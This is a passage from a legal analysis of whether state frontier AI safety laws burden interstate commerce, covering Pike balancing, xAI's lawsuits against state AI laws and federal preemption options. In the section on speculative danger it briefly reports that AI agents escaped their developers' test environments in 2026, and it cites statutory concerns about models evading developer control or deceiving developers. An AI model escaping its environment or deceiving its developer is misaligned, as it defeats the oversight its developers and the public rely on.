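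New York's express clause already exempts the oil company, but it still covers too much. If a single employee used an internal model from a Manhattan office, the act might apply because the model would be operating partly in New York. The clause may also cover developers whose models other companies bring into the state. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads the act as applying to developers "who make their models available in New York", which would be a sounder limit if courts adopted it.

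At the same time, the clause leaves out some of the models that worried the legislature most. If an unreleased model with no presence in New York escaped its developer's control in Texas and injured someone there, the developer would not have to report the incident to New York. The state could extend the act by requiring any company that serves New Yorkers to report such incidents at all its laboratories. It would then have to persuade a court that the sale of one model in New York gives the state enough connection to require reports about another.

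## Weighing burdens on interstate commerce against local benefits

A state law can treat every company alike and still burden interstate commerce far more than it benefits the state. Critics of state AI laws rely heavily on this objection because, as Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* concludes, none of the significant ones discriminates against out-of-state companies.

### The cantaloupe case

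Courts take the balancing test from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970). Bruce Church, a farming company, had spent more than $3 million developing dry land near Parker, Arizona, where it grew exceptionally good cantaloupes. The fruit spoiled quickly and the company had no packing shed in Parker, so it sent the melons 31 miles to its shed in Blythe, California. Workers there packed them in boxes that named the Californian packer.

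In 1968 an Arizona official ordered a company called Bruce Church to pack its melons before they left the state. The company had a crop worth about $700,000 to harvest, and both sides agreed that to comply it would have to build a packing plant costing about $200,000. Arizona had passed its packing law to stop growers from shipping poor fruit in deceptive boxes, but nobody accused Bruce Church of doing that. The state wanted buyers to know that the company's melons came from Arizona, so that other Arizona growers would share in their reputation.

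The Court ruled for the company. Justice Potter Stewart's opinion, read together with later cases, gives a judge four questions to answer:

1. Does the law treat local and outside businesses alike, and does it serve a legitimate local purpose?
2. Does it substantially burden interstate commerce?
3. Is that burden clearly excessive compared with the law's local benefits? A challenger who shows only that the costs are slightly higher will lose.
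4. Could the state have achieved as much with less effect on interstate commerce?

Stewart called Arizona's interest legitimate but "minimal at best". He wrote that the nature of the burden mattered more than its size, because the state was making a company do work in Arizona that it could do more efficiently elsewhere. He said a more compelling interest might have justified even this burden, and he distinguished the order from safety laws.

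None of the three AI acts requires a company to train, test or audit its models in the state. A challenger would therefore have to show that the ordinary costs of compliance are very high or that the benefits are close to zero, and preferably both.

### Costs to a company and costs to commerce

Money that a company spends on compliance isn't necessarily a burden on interstate commerce. The distinction mattered in *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1945. Arizona had limited passenger trains to 14 cars and freight trains to 70, while railways elsewhere ran many longer ones. The limits cost the two railways that crossed the state about $1 million a year. The limits also delayed traffic, because crews had to break up long trains on the way into Arizona and reassemble them on the way out.

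The Court struck down Arizona's limits but distinguished them from state laws that required trains to carry full crews. Those laws had also cost the railways money, but they had not seriously impeded the trains.

The U.S. Supreme Court made a similar point in *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines, Inc.* (1959), the Illinois mudguard case that Chief Justice Roberts cited in *Pork Producers*. Fitting the new guards would initially have cost each trucking company between $4,500 and $45,840. The Court said it would have upheld the rule if cost had been the only problem.

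An AI developer pays its compliance staff's salaries itself. In the Ninth Circuit, which would hear an appeal over California's SB 53, compliance costs alone do not count as a significant burden. A state rule that delayed a model's release across the country would be closer to the case of the delayed trains, because it would also harm customers in the other 49 states.

Most published estimates of the cost of AI regulation concern laws other than those on frontier AI. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) cites industry estimates that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of AI systems. It also says California's privacy and cybersecurity rules cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year. Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, cites a forecast that Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination would cost the technology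 sector more than 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion in output. Perault and Ramaswamy, writing for Andreessen Horowitz, cite a study of Europe's privacy law in which small companies' profits fell by 12% and large companies' by less than 5%.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate for the three frontier acts. A challenger would need one, because the Court said in Southern Pacific that it would not strike down a state law without relevant facts to support an informed judgment.

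Suppose, for illustration, that one state's act costs a developer $1 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for a large developer, and 0.01% for a company with $10 billion. The pork producers alleged a 9.2% rise in production costs, and four justices still saw no substantial burden. For a developer at the threshold whose costs roughly equal its revenue, a 9.2% increase would be about $46 million a year.

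Companies would also bear some of the cost even without the laws. Bullock writes that SB 53 merely requires the sort of safety protocols that every frontier developer already creates and publishes. If so, a court should count only the burdens the law adds, such as the cost of reporting to the state and the risk of a penalty for breaking a commitment.

Illinois's yearly audit could add more cost, because a developer would have to pay the auditor and take its own safety and security staff away from other work. A company trying to show a judge a large, well-documented cost would probably start with the audit.

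### Andreessen Horowitz's argument and the reply

Four justices in Pork Producers saw no substantial burden, partly because pork companies had several ways to respond to the law. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI companies, especially small ones, have fewer choices:

- A developer cannot be sure of leaving a state's market, because someone may use its model there anyway.
- It cannot separate its operations by state, because a disclosure about how it develops a model covers the model that everyone uses.
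- It often cannot pass on the cost, because leading developers offer free versions of their products and have no price to raise.

The point about separate operations is correct, but it matters less for AI developers than it did for pork producers. A farmer who gives every pig more room pays for the extra space for each animal, including those sold in Texas. A developer that writes a safety framework for New York can publish the same document everywhere at almost no further cost, no matter how many Texans use the model.

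The argument about free products is weak for the companies with the most duties, because a large developer by definition has more than $500 million in revenue. Perault and Ramaswamy concede that a judge might regard free access as just a company's preferred way of doing business, which the dormant commerce clause does not protect.

They also warn that safety rules can make AI products worse. Staff who assess catastrophic risks have less time to fix everyday problems, and a company that must study a product's risks but not its benefits may decide not to release something useful. The argument resembles the pork producers' prediction that group housing would spread disease, which Roberts thought courts should consider. It could become serious if a developer showed that it had delayed a particular safety fix to complete a state's paperwork.

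However, Perault and Ramaswamy overstate how much support their position had in Pork Producers. They write that the four dissenting justices would have invalidated California's law, but those justices voted only to let the claim go forward.

The firm also claims that the laws would do little good. Perault and Ramaswamy say that protocols, disclosures and audits are procedures with no clear connection to safety, and that a malicious developer could complete them all and still offer harmful technology. They expect any benefits to shrink as the technology changes, and cite as an example a 1998 child safety law that lists fax as a way to give consent.

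Bullock replies that this is a policy judgment, and that New York's legislature evidently made the opposite one. He quotes Justice Gorsuch's statement that such choices "usually belong to the people and their elected representatives". He also notes that Arizona was defending its growers' reputation when it lost the cantaloupe case, whereas the AI laws are about safety.

He is probably right about how a court would rule, but judges have sometimes rejected a state's view of what is safe. In Southern Pacific, the trial court found that Arizona's limits made railways more dangerous. Shorter trains reduced the jolts between cars that injured some workers, but the company had to run 4,304 more freight trains in 1938, and more trains meant more collisions. In Bibb, the trial court found that the curved mudguards were no safer than straight ones and could make brakes overheat.

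Illinois and Arizona lost after trials in which the evidence suggested that their rules did no good or caused harm. Perault and Ramaswamy have a plausible theory about the AI laws but no comparable evidence. Without such evidence, a challenger would struggle to overcome what the U.S. Supreme Court called the "strong presumption of validity" of safety measures.

California also arguably deserves more deference than New York or Illinois. In a footnote in Southern Pacific, the Court observed that politics is less likely to correct a law whose burden falls on people outside the state. SB 53 falls mostly on companies based in California, which can lobby their own legislators. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes the act as the end of a "years-long lobbying battle". The main developers have less local influence in New York and Illinois, though they lobby there too.

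### Is the danger too speculative?

A draft of the December 2025 order dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk. The White House dropped that phrase from the final version, as Bullock notes, but a company could still argue in court that the risk is speculative. No AI model is known to have caused a disaster on the scale that the acts describe.

In 2026, however, AI agents acted outside their developers' test environments, including the OpenAI agents whose break-ins Florida cites in its lawsuit. One of the dangers in SB 53 is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and these incidents make that danger difficult to call purely speculative.

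The incidents do not show that a similar escape would kill dozens of people. They also do not show that the state laws work, since SB 53 was already in force. A break-in that injured nobody might not be reportable under the three acts unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This is a fair criticism of the laws, although it suggests that states should require more reports rather than fewer.

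The test refers to "putative" local benefits, meaning the benefits a law is supposed to have. That wording helps a state trying to prevent a rare disaster, since the state cannot point to a long record of past ones. Justice Barrett's objection to balancing in Pork Producers would also have less force, because a court would be weighing costs against lives and property rather than against a moral judgment about pigs.

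The benefits must also be local. In *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an Indiana law on corporate takeovers but agreed that Indiana had no interest in protecting nonresident shareholders of out-of-state companies. New York could therefore count a disaster's likely victims in New York, but perhaps not those in Ohio, even though its act covers deaths and injuries anywhere.

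A judge would need to know what an act costs, how much damage a disaster would do in the state, and how far the act reduces the chance of one. Suppose that an act costs ten developers $1 million each a year, and that a tenth of the damage from any disaster would occur in the state. Leaving aside deaths and injuries, the act's benefits to the state would equal its cost if it reduced the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by ten percentage points, which is a large reduction to expect from paperwork. For a $100 billion disaster, such as a severe pandemic, a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point would be enough.

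Nobody knows these probabilities, and the uncertainty helps the state, because a judge who cannot tell whether an act's burden on interstate commerce exceeds its local benefits can hardly call that burden clearly excessive.

In the last part of the Pike test, a court considers whether the state could achieve the same benefits with less effect on interstate commerce. For example, New York could accept a copy of the incident report that a company sends to California, and Illinois could accept an audit that a company had commissioned for another regulator. These changes would be sensible, especially if more states require audits, but they would save companies so little at present that a court is unlikely to strike down an act for lacking them.

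### When state rules conflict

State laws that are each cheap to obey may be costly or impossible to obey together. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Eliminating State Law "Obstruction" of National Artificial Intelligence Policy* treats conflicting state rules as a separate, "more amorphous" part of the dormant commerce clause. The distinction could matter to a judge who dislikes balancing. In *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America*, Justice Scalia wrote that he would uphold Indiana's law without weighing burdens against benefits, because it neither discriminated nor created an impermissible risk of inconsistent regulation.

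Southern Pacific and Bibb involved different degrees of conflict between state laws. In Southern Pacific, a railway could have obeyed every state's law by running short trains everywhere, and Arizona's limit often did determine the length of passenger trains from Los Angeles to El Paso, Texas. The Court still struck down the limit because complying was so wasteful. The company had to run over 30% more trains in Arizona than it would have without the limit.

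In Bibb, Illinois required curved mudguards and Arkansas required straight ones, which were legal in at least 45 states, so truckers would have had to change guards when driving between the two states. Trucking companies also often passed trailers to one another to complete a journey, and a company that operated in Illinois could not force its partners elsewhere to fit Illinois guards. Such exchanges made up more than 60% of the business of five of the six companies that sued.

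The three AI acts currently create neither problem. Suppose a developer establishes at noon on March 1 that a critical safety incident has occurred. New York and Illinois allow it 72 hours, until noon on March 4, while California allows 15 days, until March 16. The developer can send the same information to all three states by March 4. If the incident poses an imminent danger to life, all three set a 24-hour deadline.

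The 72-hour deadline may not always come first. If the company saw warning signs on March 1 but lacked enough facts to recognise an incident until March 15, its 72 hours would end on March 18. California's 15 days might end on March 16 if a court decided they began with the first signs. The company could still comply with every act by reporting before the earliest deadline.

The company could handle the other duties in much the same way. A single framework as detailed as New York requires should satisfy all three states. The company would also have to register in New York and Illinois and, from 2028, pay for the Illinois audit. None of the acts forbids anything that another requires, so a developer can comply with all of them by meeting the strictest version of each duty. Unlike a railway running shorter trains, the developer would not have to provide a slower or more expensive service in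 other states.

Dunne (2026) writes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that the three laws appear to be an "intentionally coordinated set", and CSIS sees signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) looked at state AI regulation more broadly and found that it was not the dire "patchwork" the administration describes.

Critics also worry about what other states will do. By March 2026, lawmakers in 45 states had introduced 1,561 AI-related bills, according to FREOPP's *AI Regulation Is Coming to Your State*. In *Southern Pacific*, the Court similarly counted 164 bills to limit train lengths that state legislators had introduced since 1920. Only three had passed, but the justices still considered what would happen if every state set its own limit.

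The number of AI bills is a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers, because many cover other subjects, such as chatbots and hiring. The burden depends more on how much the states' requirements overlap. If all 50 states had frontier laws that each required $1 million of separate work every year, the total would be $50 million, or 10% of revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold. If one framework and one report satisfied every state, the total might be only a little over $1 million.

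A reporting deadline in one state can conflict with a waiting period in another. Suppose New York required developers to publish every incident within 72 hours, while California prohibited publication for 15 days to give other developers time to fix the same weakness. A company subject to both laws would have to break one of them. Showing the report only to New Yorkers would not solve the problem, because the news would quickly reach California. Two deadlines for the same report cannot conflict in this way, because a company can meet both by publishing before the earlier one.

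A judge would then have to decide which state's law should yield. In Bibb, Illinois lost because its mudguard requirement differed from almost every other state's rules and had no proven advantage. But the Court said that if the case for a new safety device were strong enough, the other states might have to yield instead. New York could argue that publication lets people protect themselves, and California that it gives attackers ideas. If both had good evidence, a judge would have little basis for preferring one, and Congress would be much better placed to choose.

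In CTS, the Court found no risk of conflicting state rules because each state was regulating voting rights only in the corporations it had chartered. States could try to copy this by letting only a developer's home state regulate its safety practices. A company could then choose its regulator by moving, and New Yorkers would depend on California or Texas for their protection. The Court also relied on a long tradition of state authority over corporations, and there is no similar tradition for AI safety.

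### The early internet

The idea that states cannot regulate the internet separately owes much to American Libraries Association v. Pataki (1997), in which a federal trial court struck down a New York law on adult material online. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* explains that the decision rested on the factual premise that publishers could not tell which of their readers were in New York, so they would have had to follow New York's rule for everyone.

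The essay argues that this premise is out of date because online services can now locate users and offer different features in different states. It cites Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on some pornography sites and took account of how the internet had changed. Paxton was a free speech case, so it does not directly change dormant commerce clause doctrine, but it makes the premise harder to defend.

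Knowing where users are would help a developer that had to block a feature in Illinois, but not one that had to follow a state's rule about training, since developers cannot cheaply train a separate model for one state. The Pataki reasoning therefore still has some force for training rules, and for information that a company cannot keep within one state once it is public. It is much less relevant to the current frontier acts, because a developer can publish one framework for everyone without breaking any state's law.

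### Proposals for a stronger test

Some critics want judges to restrain state laws more. The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Laws with Out-of-State Economic Impacts* (2025) argues that the Supreme Court's reluctance to weigh local benefits against harm in other states has weakened an important constitutional check. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* maintains that AI involves interstate commerce much more than older technologies did, so comparisons with pork are misleading. The difference may be smaller than R Street suggests, since California imports almost all its pork through a national supply chain.

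Frazier (2026), in *The Obstruction Doctrine*, an analysis for the libertarian Cato Institute, proposes a new rule. He thinks courts have long applied it without giving it a name. Under his proposal, a state law would be unconstitutional if it did any one of three things:

- closed off access to a national market
- fragmented a subject that demands a uniform national rule
- impeded a sustained federal initiative

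Frazier draws on Buck v. Kuykendall (1925). Buck wanted to run a bus line between Seattle and Portland, Oregon, on a highway the federal government had helped pay for. Washington State refused permission because it thought the route already had enough services. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the state's primary purpose was to prohibit competition, not to make the road safer or preserve it.

Under this doctrine, a judge would ask whether the state had damaged the structure that a national market needs, rather than weigh burdens against benefits. Frazier argues that the doctrine can survive Pork Producers because that decision cast doubt only on weighing a state's moral preferences against economic burdens, and left the principles of market access and national uniformity untouched.

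He applies the uniformity principle to New York's RAISE Act. He says a developer cannot train models that simultaneously comply with New York's mandates, California's expectations and whatever other states may require, so the strictest state would end up governing the whole country.

Neither New York nor California tells developers how to train a model, so this description of their laws is wrong. One framework can probably satisfy both. Frazier's concern would be stronger if states began to require different training data or different safeguards inside the model.

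He has some support in Southern Pacific, where the U.S. Supreme Court said that some subjects need a single national rule and struck down Arizona's limits on train length even though Congress had not set any. But the Court reached that result by weighing the evidence. Frazier writes that Arizona had evidence for its law, while the Court concluded that the limits offered "at most slight and dubious advantage" for safety. A court that followed the decision would have to examine how much New York's act burdens interstate commerce and what it achieves.

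The proposal also fits poorly with Pork Producers. Frazier sees silence from Congress as a possible sign that the Constitution reserves a subject for national authority. Gorsuch drew nearly the opposite lesson when he told the producers to take their request to Congress and urged judges to be extremely cautious in the meantime. Kavanaugh's complaint that California was in effect setting rules for pig farms nationwide is close to Frazier's complaint about New York, but no other justice joined Kavanaugh's opinion.

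The rule about federal initiatives would be an even larger change. Frazier would let judges infer a federal policy from decades of investment, even if no federal statute conflicts with the state's law. He relies on Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways (1981), a case about truck lengths in Iowa, but he quotes a plurality opinion. As the Harvard Law Review essay points out, federal policy ordinarily displaces state law only when Congress has acted or authorised someone else to act. Frazier's rule could let a judge treat the federal government's decision not to regulate AI as a reason to stop the states from regulating it.

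The doctrine would also require judges to make policy choices. To decide whether frontier AI "demands" one national rule, a judge would have to weigh the harm from 50 different rules against what the states would gain from them. This closely resembles Pike balancing, except that a state would have less opportunity to defend its law with evidence of its benefits. Frazier also accepts that striking down a state law may leave no rule at all. For frontier AI, that would mean losing existing state safeguards before Congress had replaced them.

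Frazier acknowledges that each part of the doctrine rests on a handful of cases and needs much more support. No court is known to have adopted it. The doctrine would be most attractive when two duties truly conflict, such as a duty to publish an incident immediately and a duty to keep it quiet for 15 days, but a judge could already decide that case under Bibb.

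## Court challenges to state AI laws so far

No court appears to have ruled on whether a state AI law violates the dormant commerce clause. As of early December 2026, nobody appeared to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. The closest cases concern other kinds of AI law. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has sued officials in three states, but it made commerce clause claims only in Colorado.

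| State | What the law covers | xAI sued | Constitutional claims | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Public summaries of training data | December 2025 | Free speech, taking of property, vagueness | Judge refused to block the law; xAI appealed |
| Colorado | Discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring | April 2026 | Free speech, extraterritoriality, Pike balancing, vagueness, equal protection | State agreed to hold off enforcement, then replaced the law |
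| Minnesota | AI tools that create realistic nude images of people | July 2026 | Free speech | Judge twice refused to block the law; xAI appealed |

### The Justice Department's task force

In the Justice Department memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), issued on January 9, the attorney general created the task force that President Trump's December 2025 order required. The task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state laws that conflict with the president's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework.

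The memo repeats the order's three grounds for suing: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful". The memo doesn't name any state law or explain how one might burden commerce. The task force has to consult White House advisers about which laws to challenge.

The Commerce Department's list of onerous state laws, which might have shown the likely targets, was due by March 11 but had still not appeared in late April, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026). By then the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit over the Colorado law, the first time it had gone to court over a state AI law, but it did not make a commerce clause argument.

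### Colorado

Colorado's SB 24-205 covered AI systems of any size, not just frontier models, if they played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. It required developers to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" and to disclose what they knew about the risk. Governor Jared Polis signed it in 2024 with "reservations", and the legislature later postponed its start to June 30, 2026.

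xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* counts six constitutional claims. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) is mostly about free speech. The company said the law would force Grok to promote the state's views on racial justice. Two of the six claims concerned interstate commerce.

The first was extraterritoriality. The law protected any "consumer", defined as a Colorado resident, even outside Colorado. xAI imagined a health care company with clinics but no offices in the state. If a Coloradan visited one of its clinics elsewhere and the staff used Grok to make a medical decision, xAI could be liable even though everything had happened outside Colorado. The example resembles the out-of-state art sales in Sam Francis.

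In its complaint, xAI relied on Justice Gorsuch's footnote about laws that directly regulate outside transactions "by those with no connection to the State". But xAI could challenge the law only if the law applied to it, and the law applied only to developers doing business in Colorado. xAI therefore had to say that it did business in the state and had many users there, which weakened its claim. NetChoice, a technology trade group, made a similar objection on behalf of developers with "no in-state presence", though the law would not have covered a developer that did no business in Colorado.

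A challenger to Illinois's SB 315 might avoid this problem. For example, the Texas oil company with its own internal model could truthfully say both that the act covered it and that it had no connection to Illinois.

xAI's other commerce claim was that the law failed Pike balancing. The company said it might have to retrain Grok for the whole country. It called the law's benefits speculative because the legislature had made no findings that AI systems were discriminating, and because older state and federal laws already banned discrimination. It also quoted Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, who had called the bill "really problematic". These arguments would be weaker against the frontier acts, because California and New York made findings about the dangers and none of the three acts requires a company to retrain a model.

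The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) calls this its first intervention in a challenge to state AI regulation. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), the department relied only on the Equal Protection Clause, which limits a government's power to treat people differently by race or sex. It made two arguments:

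- The law compelled discrimination, because developers could avoid liability for unequal outcomes only by taking race and sex into account.
- The law also authorised discrimination, because it exempted efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". Cooper and colleagues point out that the announcement didn't mention the task force and that the department's complaint didn't discuss effects on other states.

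The case paused almost at once. In a joint motion with xAI and the Justice Department, quoted by StateScoop, Weiser said he did not intend to enforce the law until he finished writing rules for it. He would not start writing them until the legislative session ended, because legislators might replace the law. xAI agreed to wait for the rules before asking for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would block the law while the case continued.

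On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung protected xAI from penalties for anything it did up to 14 days after a ruling on its request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* describes this as an order blocking enforcement, which is true but could mislead, because the judge was acting on a request from both sides and did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

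Legislators introduced a replacement on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It mostly requires companies to tell people when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them.

The privacy group EPIC wrote in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the change might make some or all of xAI's claims moot, leaving a court nothing to decide on them. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that represents xAI in its California case, still described the suit as pending in May in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) and said the suit could delay the new law. No ruling on the two commerce claims is known.

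### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources, its size and whether any of it was under copyright.

xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argued that the details the law required it to disclose were trade secrets that would help rivals copy its models. It said California was taking xAI's property without paying for it, compelling the company to speak, and using terms too vague to follow. It did not mention the commerce clause, and such a claim would have been hard to make because xAI was based in Palo Alto and the law covers only systems that Californians can use.

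On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law. He thought the law probably regulated commercial speech, which states may restrict more freely than political speech, according to excerpts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). California therefore had to show that the law directly advanced a substantial interest and was no more extensive than necessary. Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries the law requires.

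His ruling was tentative, though. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its speech claim, but a preliminary injunction requires a company to show that it is likely to win. Evidence could still show that the summaries did little for consumers or that California had demanded more than it needed. He also wanted a fuller record before reaching a final view on vagueness.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* expects much more litigation. A decision there on compelled disclosure would bind the federal trial judges who would hear a challenge to SB 53, but it would not answer any commerce clause question.

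### Minnesota's nudification ban

In May 2026, Minnesota's legislators voted 197 to 1 to ban AI tools that create realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* gives the penalty as $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency order on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4.

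Frank's main reason was xAI's delay of nearly three months, which he wrote "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm", as quoted in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). To get a preliminary injunction, a company has to show that it faces irreparable harm, meaning damage that a later victory could not undo. Frank also found that the public interest strongly favoured the state.

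The judge did not consider whether the law probably violated the First Amendment. Minnesota argued in a separate motion that xAI had no right to sue, but he put that motion on hold. xAI appealed the day it lost. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, called the ruling a defeat for the Justice Department too, because the department had backed xAI.

xAI relied only on free speech, even though Minnesota is in the Eighth Circuit, whose 2025 decision on drug prices is the most helpful recent precedent for an extraterritoriality claim.

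Frank's reasoning about delay could hurt anyone who now tries to stop New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 from taking effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version in March 2026, and Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 in July, so by December 2026 a challenger to either would have waited longer than xAI did. Judges in New York and Illinois don't have to follow a Minnesota ruling, but many courts treat delay the same way.

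### Why challengers prefer free speech claims

A company that objects to a disclosure duty often has better prospects under the First Amendment than under the commerce clause. In Pike balancing, the challenger must show that a law's burden clearly exceeds its benefits, while a state that compels speech usually has to justify doing so. A company can also make the speech argument against its own state, and a win would help it resist similar duties in other states or in a future federal law. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, writes that xAI's theory, if courts accepted it, would call SB 53 and the RAISE Act into question, along with many financial and environmental disclosure rules. Judges may be cautious about accepting such a broad theory. In August 2026, Judge John Cronan dismissed a suit by X, Musk's social media company,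 against a New York law that requires platforms to report how they monitor hate speech and disinformation. According to Stempel (2026), in *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk’s X challenging New York hate speech*, Cronan held that the law required only "purely factual and uncontroversial information". A safety framework involves more judgment, since a developer must explain when it would consider a model dangerous, so a challenger to the RAISE Act might have a somewhat better case.

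### Which companies and states can sue

A federal court will hear a challenge only from someone whom the law has injured or is about to injure, a requirement called standing. A company can sue without first breaking the law if it faces a credible threat of enforcement. In its challenge to Colorado's AI law, xAI argued that the law regulated Grok directly, that Attorney General Phil Weiser had a duty to enforce it, and that he had not ruled out enforcing it against the company. xAI sued Weiser rather than Colorado because states are generally immune from such suits in federal court.

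Any large frontier developer could say much the same about SB 53. A start-up that has never trained a model above the computing threshold probably could not, because the act imposes no duties on it. Andreessen Horowitz would have a similar problem, since an investor generally cannot sue over harm to a company it owns shares in.

A trade group could sue for its members under the standing test from Hunt, the North Carolina apple case. The group must have at least one member who could sue alone, the case must relate to the group's purpose, and the court must be able to decide it without the members taking part individually. The last condition could be hard to meet for a Pike claim, which may depend on each company's costs.

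Another state might also sue. In Wyoming v. Oklahoma (1992), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that made power plants burn some local coal, after Wyoming showed that it was losing tax revenue. But the Court can refuse to hear disputes between states, and in 2019 it declined to hear a challenge by Missouri and other states to California's rules on eggs.

### Can the United States sue?

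The task force's memo assumes that the federal government can ask a court to strike down a state law for burdening interstate commerce. If Congress had passed a conflicting law, the government could sue to enforce it, as it did over Arizona's immigration law in 2010. It is less clear that the government can sue when Congress has not legislated on the subject, which is when the dormant commerce clause applies.

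The Justice Department's best precedent is In re Debs (1895), in which the Supreme Court let the government get a court order against union leaders who were obstructing interstate commerce and the mail during a national railway strike. In Sanitary District of Chicago v. United States (1925), the Court let the government stop Chicago from diverting too much water from Lake Michigan and wrote that the attorney general needed no statute to bring the suit. The department also took a broad view of its power in 2025, when it included commerce clause claims in suits against New York and Vermont over laws that charge fossil fuel companies for climate damage.

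A state could reply that both old cases involved physical obstructions to transport, in areas where Congress had already legislated. The Constitution gives the commerce power to Congress, and a suit over SB 53 would let the president's lawyers pursue a policy that Congress has not enacted. The state could also cite United States v. City of Philadelphia (1980), in which the Third Circuit refused to let the Justice Department sue over police brutality without a statute authorising the suit, partly because Congress had repeatedly declined to pass one.

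In Colorado, the Justice Department had statutory authority to join the lawsuit. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets it join an equal protection case about race, sex, religion or national origin if the attorney general certifies that the case is important to the public. That provision would not help the department challenge the frontier AI acts, because they don't classify people in any of these ways. It also applies only after someone else has sued.

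The Supreme Court has never settled whether the department can bring such a suit itself. Debs gives it a reasonable argument, but that case concerned a blocked railway, which is very different from a safety framework. The department could instead support a company's lawsuit, as the federal government supported the pork producers, but it would need to find a company willing to sue.

### Why the largest developers may not sue

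OpenAI and Anthropic would have standing to challenge SB 53, but they have shown little interest in suing over disclosure laws. Sokhansanj notes that both posted summaries under AB 2013 instead of joining xAI's challenge. Even xAI published its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* on December 30, 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect.

A company that already publishes a framework can still sue, because the act exposes it to penalties for breaking commitments it could otherwise drop. But its existing practice would make the burden look small in Pike balancing. After nearly a year of complying with SB 53, it would also struggle to show it needed an urgent court order.

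Developers also have commercial reasons not to sue. Industry lobbyists wanted Illinois to help create a de facto national standard, and overturning the current laws might lead states to write tougher or more varied ones. A lawsuit could also force a developer to hand over internal safety records, which would be unwelcome in a year when AI agents had escaped from their test environments.

This could change when a state tries to collect a penalty. If California sued a developer for dropping a safeguard in a Texas laboratory, the developer could raise the commerce clause as a defence, much as OpenAI can in Florida's suit against it. The developer would not have to prove standing or show that SB 53 was invalid in every application. The Illinois audit could also prompt a challenge once companies must start paying for it in 2028.

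## What Congress may do: consent, preemption and funding conditions

Congress can settle most of the dispute over the dormant commerce clause by passing a law. It can approve state AI laws that courts would otherwise strike down, preempt laws that courts would uphold, or offer states money to stop enforcing their AI laws. By early December 2026 it had done none of these for frontier AI.

### Approving a state law

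The leading case on congressional consent is about insurance. Courts had long treated insurance as outside interstate commerce, so states taxed and regulated it freely. In 1944 the Supreme Court decided that it was interstate commerce, which exposed many state laws to challenge. Congress responded the next year with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which declared that state regulation and taxation of insurance were in the public interest and that "silence on the part of the Congress" should not be read as a barrier to either.

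Prudential, a New Jersey company, then challenged a 3% South Carolina tax on the premiums that out-of-state insurers earned in the state. South Carolina insurers did not pay it. Such open discrimination would normally make a tax unconstitutional, but in Prudential Insurance Co. v. Benjamin (1946) the Court upheld this one because Congress had approved such laws.

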